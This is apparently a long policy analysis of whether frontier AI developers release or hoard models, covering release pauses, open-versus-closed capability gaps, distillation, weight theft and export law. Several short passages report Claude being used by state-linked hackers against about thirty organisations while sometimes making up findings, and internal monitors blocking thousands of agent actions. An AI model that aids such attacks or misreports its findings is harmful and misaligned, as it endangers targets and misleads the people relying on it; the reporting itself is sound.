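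Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers kept access to the models already released. The pause applied to models that Anthropic might already have. Unlike a training delay, which also holds back the developer, a release pause can widen the gap between what the developer's staff can use and what its customers can.

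Anthropic planned to experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in its own research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, its CEO, called this a small first step.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later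 stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an insider would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had made other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

Investors did not seem worried by the six-week delay, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors may have thought that the delay was too short to matter, or that a reputation for caution was worth more than the lost time.

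### Which motives are documented

The table separates what developers have said about their motives from what other people have inferred.

| Motive | What developers have said | What outsiders can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and investors | OpenAI sold access and licensed Microsoft to pay for research | How long a company would withhold a model while losing customers |
| Users' data | OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 partly to learn from users' feedback | Whether the wish for data has ever decided a release |
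| Reputation | Amodei says that responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers | Whether any model was withheld mainly for publicity |
| Safety | The main reason given for withholding GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, and for Anthropic's pause | How much of each delay safety alone would explain |
| Fear of copying | OpenAI cited competition over GPT-4, and Anthropic blocks distillation | Whether fear of foreign misuse or of lost sales matters more |
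| Advantage in products | No leading developer has given this as a reason to withhold a model | Whether limits on customers were meant to help the developer's own work |

Revenue is the best-documented reason to release a model, and it also limits how long a company can wait. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each seemed in September to be trying to look more concerned about safety than the other, without slowing down so much that customers left for a better model.

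It is less clear whether developers release models to gather data. Feedback helps a developer find faults, and some companies train on consumers' conversations. But Anthropic says it will not train new models on the business traffic it has to keep for 30 days under Fable 5's rules. It keeps that traffic to detect misuse, and says the policy has damaged its goodwill with customers.

Safety and reputation are hard to separate as motives, because a company that acts responsibly will usually want people to know. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts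 that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not. A good reputation can make up for some of that loss, so such a decision is only moderate evidence that the company acted purely for safety.

The best hint of an advantage in products comes from drug design. Anthropic reported in June that its protein designers did parts of their work about ten times faster with Mythos 5, and that it was investigating promising candidates for nine of 14 drug targets. At the time, Fable 5 passed most biology questions to a weaker model, so Anthropic's scientists had a tool that most drug companies did not. Anthropic had a serious safety reason for the restriction, since the same skills could help someone design a dangerous virus, and it planned to give selected biologists access. But a developer that wanted to enter the drug business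 would at first have behaved in much the same way.

### Late release and lasting exclusivity

Most models developers have withheld on safety grounds later reached the public in some form. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after nine months. The public got a model as strong as Mythos Preview after nine weeks, although without its full hacking ability. The June order kept Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks. In each case, the developer had said it hoped to release the model or something like it.

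The weights and training methods of the leading closed models have stayed exclusive much longer. OpenAI has sold the use of its models since 2020 without publishing the weights of its best ones, and Anthropic has never published the weights of any Claude model. This makes little difference to most customers, who want the models' answers, but it matters a great deal to a government or competitor that wants to run a model without permission or build the next one.

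A developer can also keep a lasting advantage without holding back any one model for long. Suppose it finishes a better model every four months and releases each one four months after finishing it. Customers eventually get every model, but the developer's staff always have one that is a generation better. If that model also speeds up their research, the delay may help them more than its length suggests.

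Some of the people who spoke to Mills favoured going further, to lasting exclusivity, in which the companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and outsiders would get only products made with them. Neither company had adopted this policy by early December 2026. Anthropic had said its pause was meant to let its safeguards catch up, but it had not set an end date.

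## How quickly AI capabilities reach other developers

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released, so public measurements of a developer's lead compare only released models. Most of these measurements use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to many models and score the same way.

### The leading closed models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index the best closed developers are usually weeks apart. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher 23 days later, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after 11 weeks. By March 2026 Google had passed both companies and OpenAI had passed Google again. These margins were a point or two and each score could be wrong by several, so the exact order is unreliable,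 but none of the three companies had a long lead. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leader since March 2023, about one every three to four months.

Customers leave an overtaken model quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can switch models by changing one line of code. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of what it lost. The share halved in about nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but it did not fall for translation, perhaps because older models already translated well enough.

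Income could rise even as a model's share fell, because the market grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year. OpenRouter's customers choose it because they want to be able to switch models. A bank that has tested its systems with one model will switch more slowly.

### Closed and open-weight models

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, we have to find an older closed model that performed about as well. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, above GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro. The lag was eight months if we count from GPT-5's release, or five months if we count from Gemini 3 Pro's.

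Epoch's own method allows for error in the scores. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and counted from the first closed model to reach the same score. By that measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June.

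Government testers have found longer gaps. In April, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found the model about as good as GPT-5. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from the autumn of 2026, one on hacking and one on understanding photographs of half-built furniture.

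| Tester | Subject | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | Another combined index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
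| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best available | About 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests and five months behind on AISI's short tasks. In AISI's long attacks, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best at the time. Public benchmarks also overstate the abilities of open models, whose developers seem to tune them more aggressively to the published questions. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

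It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch found that the gap in general ability widened slightly, from an average of 3 months to 4. A reasonable summary for most of 2026 is a gap of 4–8 months, with the higher figures more likely for long or unfamiliar tasks.

### Why the real lead may be longer

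Release dates can understate a developer's lead. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the public did not get a model of that class until June. A rival that released an equal model in December would appear to be six months behind, even though Anthropic would have had its own for more than nine. The rival may also have delayed its release, which would make the measured gap too long, so the net error depends on which company waited longer. A company that withholds its best models for safety reasons will probably wait longer than one that publishes weights to win users, in which case published estimates of the gap are too low.

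A lag in months also measures only how long rivals took to match an old model, and they may take much longer to match the newest one. When GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.4 by scoring 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

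Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out in July and did not repeat it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 was asked to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component and never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. They also report that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers of those models would have got less help than these scores suggest.

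### The falling price of a given score

A capability also spreads when more people can afford it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch compared the lowest cost of reaching each score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

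Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall 66 per cent a quarter at first, or about 75-fold a year, and 32 per cent a quarter two years later, or about fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competition and better technology bring the price down. In their science example, OpenAI undercut its own price, which shows that prices can fall before competition arrives. The estimate therefore measures how soon customers can afford a capability, and is only weak evidence of how soon another company can build it.

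A 13-fold fall in a year is a drop of 92 per cent, and other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall, or 80 to 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues estimate 71 per cent, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates about 40 per cent.

These studies measure different things. Epoch tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu looks at list prices across the whole market, including models that few informed buyers would choose. Zhu also measures the price per token. At the same price per token, a model that needs twice as many tokens to solve a problem costs twice as much to use. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models in the comparison that Epoch had released. Companies may also be selling below cost, as one of Roodman and Bye's readers objected,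 in which case investors are paying for part of the decline in prices.

Open models are often cheaper than the closed models they match. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved. That difference may matter more than a five-month lag to a buyer who doesn't need the best model.

### Papers, rediscovery and staff

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, each published a paper on how to train such a model. Both had rewarded their models for correct answers that a computer could check. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics. OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, as the United States showed with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.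 Keeping its method secret gave OpenAI a lead of about four months.

Two teams reached the same solution on the same day, which suggests that the idea was within reach of any strong laboratory. Something similar happened in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced two days apart that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each with 35 points out of 42. A company that independently rediscovers another's method learns only that the first one succeeded, but it ends up with a complete model and staff who know how to build the next one.

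A paper gives other developers the idea and part of the method. DeepSeek published R1's weights along with its paper, but not the training data or all of the code, and within days Hugging Face had started a public project to reconstruct the missing parts. To use the method, other developers still needed a good model to start from, a lot of computing power and people who could tell why a training run was failing.

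People who change jobs carry much more of the know-how. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly with some of the largest pay packages in the industry's history. It made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of its new lab. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Anthropic's best model of two months earlier. Meta already had enormous data centres and thousands of engineers, so the new hires don't fully explain this result. As far as anyone has shown, they brought no model weights with them, and Meta did not need those weights to build a model this capable.

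### Distillation and theft

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's product without hiring anyone. The clearest measurement of its effect is in DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model on R1's answers, which then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek instead trained the small model directly, using a method like the one that produced R1, it solved only 47 per cent.

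The student in this experiment was already a capable model, and DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use unlimited answers from it. A rival distilling a closed model sees only what the API returns, which usually excludes the model's full reasoning. Distillation transfers skill at the kinds of task the rival asks the teacher to do, but not the teacher's weights or training methods. A rival that relies on it has to distill from the teacher again for each new generation.

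In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed some 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic was reporting on its competitors while also asking for tighter controls on chip exports, and its figures do not measure how much the exchanges improved those companies' models. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature* that they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably included text generated by other companies' AI. So even a developer may not know exactly how much of its model came from distillation.

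Someone who stole a model's weights could run the full model and remove its safeguards, but would not gain the know-how to train its successor. There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, though a victim might not notice or might not disclose the theft. The best-documented recent theft was of know-how. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He copied files containing those secrets while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

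AI is also making theft easier to attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, detected in September 2025, in which hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the hackers had to check Claude's findings because it sometimes made them up.

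### Open release

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone as much of the model as a thief would get by stealing them. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer withdraw the model or ban a user, and that safeguards trained into the model are often easy to remove. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

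Users still need hardware to run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Smaller models spread further because they need less hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

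In 2026, open weights flowed mainly from China to the rest of the world, including the United States. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen call this a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want more American open models, which suggests they see the lack of a good substitute as part of the problem.

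### Computing power and unpublished methods

The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. American chip controls explain part of the difference, though smuggling weakens them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

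So far, a shortage of computing has done more to stop companies from leading than from following. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi may owe some of its score to tuning for public benchmarks. Still, a follower can skip the experiments that failed and use whatever the leaders have published or accidentally revealed. Developers also need computing to serve customers once a model is finished. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

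Keeping methods secret delays rival AI developers less than it has delayed rival jet engine makers. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 gave it a lead of about four months, while secrecy about casting turbine blades has given engine makers a lead of decades. An AI researcher who guesses a method can test it on a small model in days, and much of the necessary knowledge is already in published papers. The more lasting advantage seems to be knowing how to carry out very large training runs reliably, which few people have had the chance to practise.

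### Security and law

Each kind of security blocks only some of the routes by which capabilities spread. Guarding the weights helps against theft, and limiting suspicious accounts helps against distillation, but neither stops a researcher from resigning or a rival from having the same idea. California's courts helped chip engineers leave and compete, and they also protect AI researchers who change employers.

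American law makes it easier to restrict the release of a model than the publication of a paper. Mark and Scher argue that the constitutional right to free speech probably covers the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. Courts could therefore uphold a licensing system for model releases, though Mark and Scher think Congress would first have to pass a new law. To stop researchers from publishing, the government would probably have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The law is unsettled, and judges in the 1990s disagreed about whether free speech protected encryption programs, which are much simpler than AI models.

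On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or an API. Companies could therefore earn money abroad while keeping the weights and know-how in China. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, required a licence for foreigners to use the models at all.

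The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Nearly all the open-weight models in the comparisons above are Chinese, so if Beijing used export licensing to hold back future ones, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen, and the American companies that worried the House chairmen would have to look for other models.

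## Whether the same forces would act on highly capable AI

Measurements of the gaps between AI developers mostly compare models that people could buy or download. A developer with a much more capable model might not want to sell it.

### Why using it might pay better than selling it

In the earlier licensing example, a developer that could run six of the ten industries itself did better to license its tool to the rest, while one that could run seven did better to keep it. How many industries a developer can run depends mainly on its staff, capital and customers, and AI that can do skilled work supplies some of the staff. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company that could put as many agents to work on drug design or finance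 might enter industries it now only supplies.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the companies' finances, applies this to financial trading, which it says brings in about $200 billion a year. Suppose a model can predict that a share selling at 100 will soon rise to 101. If only one firm has the model, it can buy many shares at close to 100. If two firms have it, they bid against each other, and the price reaches 101 before either has bought much. The essay assumes that the total value of such an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Two firms would then split half the original profit, a quarter each. The second firm could not pay the first enough to make up for its loss, so the first would never license the model.

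Few uses of AI are as extreme as this. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations takes nothing from a bank that uses the same model to check contracts. The essay's argument works for trading, and perhaps for a race to patent a drug, but is weak for the ordinary office work that makes up much of the demand.

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz made a broader case in July 2026 in his newsletter, Big Technology. He expected five to seven developers near the frontier, some of which, such as Google and Meta, could afford to ignore profits for a while. Competition would push down the price of model access, and the profits would go to whoever had the best products and the computers to run them. He thought the right strategy depended on the developer's lead:

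- With a long lead over all but perhaps one rival, it should sell access to its models at a high price.
- If several developers are level, it should sell products built on its models.
- With a narrow lead, it may do best to keep its newest model and build products that competitors cannot yet match.

Kantrowitz's third case is surprising because a narrow lead gives a developer little time to exploit a secret. The developer must build a product and win customers before a competitor sells an equivalent model to everyone else. The best closed developers have usually been only weeks apart, which is little time to launch a business, though AI may make that much quicker. His first case is also less certain than it looks, because a developer with a long lead could charge a high price for an older model and keep the newest for itself.

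AI also supplies only some of what a business needs. A drug company has to run clinical trials and persuade regulators, and a bank needs a licence. Shopping centre owners could run all the shops themselves, but they rent the space to retailers who know their trade. An AI company that tried to enter every industry would alarm governments, which might confine it to a few, as the 1956 settlement confined AT&T.

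### When the model also does AI research

An owner has a different reason to keep a model exclusive if the model helps build its successor. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival when it finishes a model that doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it previously made in a year. The rival then finishes an equivalent model and speeds up too. It is still six months behind, but the gap is now twelve months of progress at the old speed. If the leader had sold the first model immediately, both companies would have sped up together. The gap would have stayed at six months of progress at the old speed, which the rival could cover in three months at the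 new speed. Selling would therefore have halved the lead in both time and progress.

By its own account, Anthropic had not reached that point by August 2026. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from 1 per cent in March, and worked with people on more than 90 per cent of it. KSL reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its successors. The estimate depends on ratings by the company's own models, and it does not measure how much Claude speeds up the tasks it leads. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did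 not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

It is unclear how much further AI has to improve to double the pace of progress. Making staff faster does not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments still need time on scarce chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a different guess, that progress would double if AI made staff work about five times as fast. If Redwood's guess is right, developers could soon have a strong reason to keep their best research models to themselves, but if Anthropic's estimate is right, that might be years away.

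The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader in the meantime, but it can hire the leader's staff, read papers and distil the models that the leader does sell. The atomic bomb and the jet engine did not speed up their own development. The nearest precedent is chipmaking, where practice with one generation helps a manufacturer make the next and few companies remain at the frontier.

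### When release is difficult or forbidden

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the leading developers to release less as their research speeds up, even if nobody forbids them to sell. Preparing a release takes people away from building the next model, because developers have to build safeguards, prepare their cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train the model for jobs their own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. Patel also thinks that if each release threatened another group of workers, companies might fear a backlash from the public or the government and prefer to work quietly.

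A government can also decide who may buy access to a model. The Trump administration was reportedly going to approve customers case by case during the limited preview of GPT-5.6, according to *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*. If officials restrict sales but not internal use, a developer ends up keeping its model to itself even if it wanted to sell access. The wartime secrecy orders suggest that officials would be slow to lift such restrictions.

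The risks of internal use weaken the safety argument for hoarding a model. Patel points out that a model whose safeguards are too unreliable for the public is also too unreliable to build its successor. In August, Anthropic's systems screened more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Many of those may have been harmless mistakes, but internal use clearly carries risks. A developer that took the danger seriously would also restrict its own use, and would then gain much less from keeping the model to itself.

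One reply to Patel is that a model could be safe enough for a few thousand supervised employees and still too dangerous to sell, because the public includes criminals who want to break into banks and the staff hopefully does not. That would justify withholding the model from the public for longer, but it would not justify letting the model work on its successor without close supervision.

### Why developers may have to sell

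Training and running the best models costs more than any company could easily pay without customers. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures summarised by Willison (2026). To earn as much from trading, Anthropic would have to take about a third of the trading industry's revenue. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison, argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption of a worldwide market, and that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred government-approved companies.

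Investors could pay instead, at least for a time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that the largest developers were planning data centres and equipment costing far more than their profits, but still concluded from Anthropic's case that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, Anthropic's sales were growing quickly, which is presumably one reason investors financed it, so its example is a poor guide to how much they would put into a company that had stopped selling. A state could also pay, as the United States did for the Manhattan Project, which needed no customers. The need for revenue therefore makes it hard for a private company to keep all its models to itself, but much less so if it sells older models or has government funding.

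The second pressure comes from rivals. In the licensing example, once another firm sold an equivalent tool, refusing to license no longer prevented any loss. Could several developers all decline to sell? Suppose each would have to spend 10 on safeguards, support and other costs of opening a model to customers. A single seller would earn 100 a year, but if they all sold, competition would bring the price down to the cost of running the model, and each would lose the 10 it had spent. They would all be better off if nobody sold than if everyone did.

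That arrangement would be fragile. A developer that sold anyway would recover its 10 in about five weeks, so it would hold back only if it expected the others to follow sooner than that. The first seller may also keep many of its customers after competitors arrive, as ChatGPT did. The leading companies already sell models, so they have paid most of their setup costs. Fosfuri's acrylic acid producers show that a few similar firms can sometimes hold back without an open agreement, but those firms all made the same product and had similar stakes. AI developers include advertising companies, cloud providers and Chinese firms that give models away, and any one of them could end the arrangement. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

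If AI resembles the bomb, secrecy would not hold rivals back for long either. Ord infers from the wartime programmes that key ideas would leak from even a developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's in roughly two months to two years. The dates in his history fit that range. The Soviet Union had a summary of Britain's MAUD report about two months after the committee finished it, and learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb about two years after American scientists isolated the element.

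Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual help from Communist sympathisers. He guesses that spying will still work, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate people as Communism did.

A leaked idea may help a rival AI developer more than leaks helped the Soviet Union, because a rival with enough chips can try the idea at once, while the Soviet Union still had to build the plants. But a delay can also set a rival back further in AI. If research goes twice as fast as before, a rival who gets an idea a year late has missed two years' worth of progress at the old speed.

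Some leaders also say they oppose hoarding. When asked about it in July, Sam Altman replied, "I want to put that in everyone's hands", and called concentrated power over AI terrifying, according to Big Technology. His answer is some evidence of his intentions, but OpenAI promised in 2015 to distribute AI widely and later stopped publishing its best models. Altman also had a commercial reason to give this answer, because customers would leave OpenAI if they expected it to cut them off.

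### How AI compares with the earlier technologies

The table shows what outsiders lacked for longest in each of the earlier cases, and whether an AI developer's rivals lack something similar.

| Earlier technology | What outsiders lacked longest | Do rival AI developers lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | Skilled artisans and capital | The strongest do not, and they hire each other's staff |
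| Atomic bomb | Plants to make uranium and plutonium | In part, because chips are scarce but on sale |
| Public-key cryptography | The idea | Rarely for more than a few months |
| Jet engines | Know-how in casting and testing blades | In part, because few people have managed the largest training runs |
| Advanced chips | Specialised machines and factory practice | Chinese developers lack the best chips, while American ones share the same suppliers |

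Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that the bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The difference in uses matters most here, because weak demand did much to slow the spread of the bomb. A country or company without advanced AI might fall behind in almost everything, so we should not expect weak demand to slow the spread of AI.

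Model weights are also much easier to copy than bomb material. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to Ord, and a second bomb required more. A thief who copies a model's weights can make as many further copies as he likes. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because a model cannot run without them and more chips let it do more work. Even so, the leading developers do not control the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The United States and Britain had a much stronger hold on high-grade uranium ore in 1945, and it was not enough to preserve the nuclear monopoly. But Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' share of computing power could become much larger within a few years.

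A developer that sells API access keeps more control than Rolls-Royce did over its Nene jet engines. Once the engines had reached the Soviet Union, Britain could not get them back. But in mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a company that sold a coding assistant built on Claude. OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Shisa AI notes that Anthropic was also promoting its own coding product to the same customers.

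In terms of the licensing example, this kind of control makes selling more attractive by reducing the expected loss. Some expected loss remains because customers keep the model's answers and can train another model on them. Soviet engineers learned more by taking the Nene apart than an API customer can learn about a model's weights, but they had only 55 engines to study, while distillers have collected millions of answers.

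Control of this kind also worries customers. Those who have seen a supplier cut off a competitor have reason to want a second source, as buyers of early microprocessors did. An open-weight model can be that source, and nobody can withdraw it. A developer that uses its power over customers too freely therefore helps the companies that publish their weights.

The attack on DES, which stayed secret for a long time, is the best precedent for a hidden AI method. But few outsiders were looking for that attack, whereas thousands of researchers are looking for better ways to train AI. A similar secret in AI is therefore unlikely to last, unless the method is so unusual that nobody else tries it or too expensive for anyone else to try.

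### Between hoarding and full release

**Older or weaker models.** A developer can keep its best model and sell the previous one, but this works only while the model on sale is at least as good as its competitors' models. A developer with an eight-month lead could hold each model back for four months and still sell one that was four months ahead of the competition. A developer with a three-week lead could not. The same limit applied to the sale of 40-bit encryption abroad. The leading developers could hold models back for longer if they all delayed their releases.

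*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that delaying a release can do harm by widening the gap between what developers can use and what the public can use. It tentatively advises against delaying a release without also slowing work inside the company.

**Finished products.** The companies could sell drugs, designs or software made with their best models and let nobody else use the models. Mills reports that some people see this as a way to keep the most advanced AI inside the leading companies. Britain did something similar with textiles when it exported cloth but banned the export of machines. Rivals learn less from a finished product than from unlimited answers from the model, because a new drug shows which molecule works but not how the model found it. But the developer has to guess what people want, and forgoes the kind of outside improvements that AT&T hoped to gain by licensing the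 transistor.

**Sharing with allies.** A government could let friendly countries or approved firms use a model that it keeps from everyone else. Hatz describes a proposal called Chips for Peace, modelled on Atoms for Peace, in which member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict exports of essential inputs to non-members. Such groups can be unstable even among close allies. The United States, for example, shut Britain out of its nuclear work in 1946. Non-members also have little reason to think such a group fair. According to a study Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international nuclear control because it suspected the plan would lock in the American lead.

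**Widely held ownership.** *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing ownership of the company developing AGI rather than sharing the technology. People and governments everywhere could buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The company's host government would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Powerful people abroad would then profit from the company's success and have less reason to race against it or attack it.

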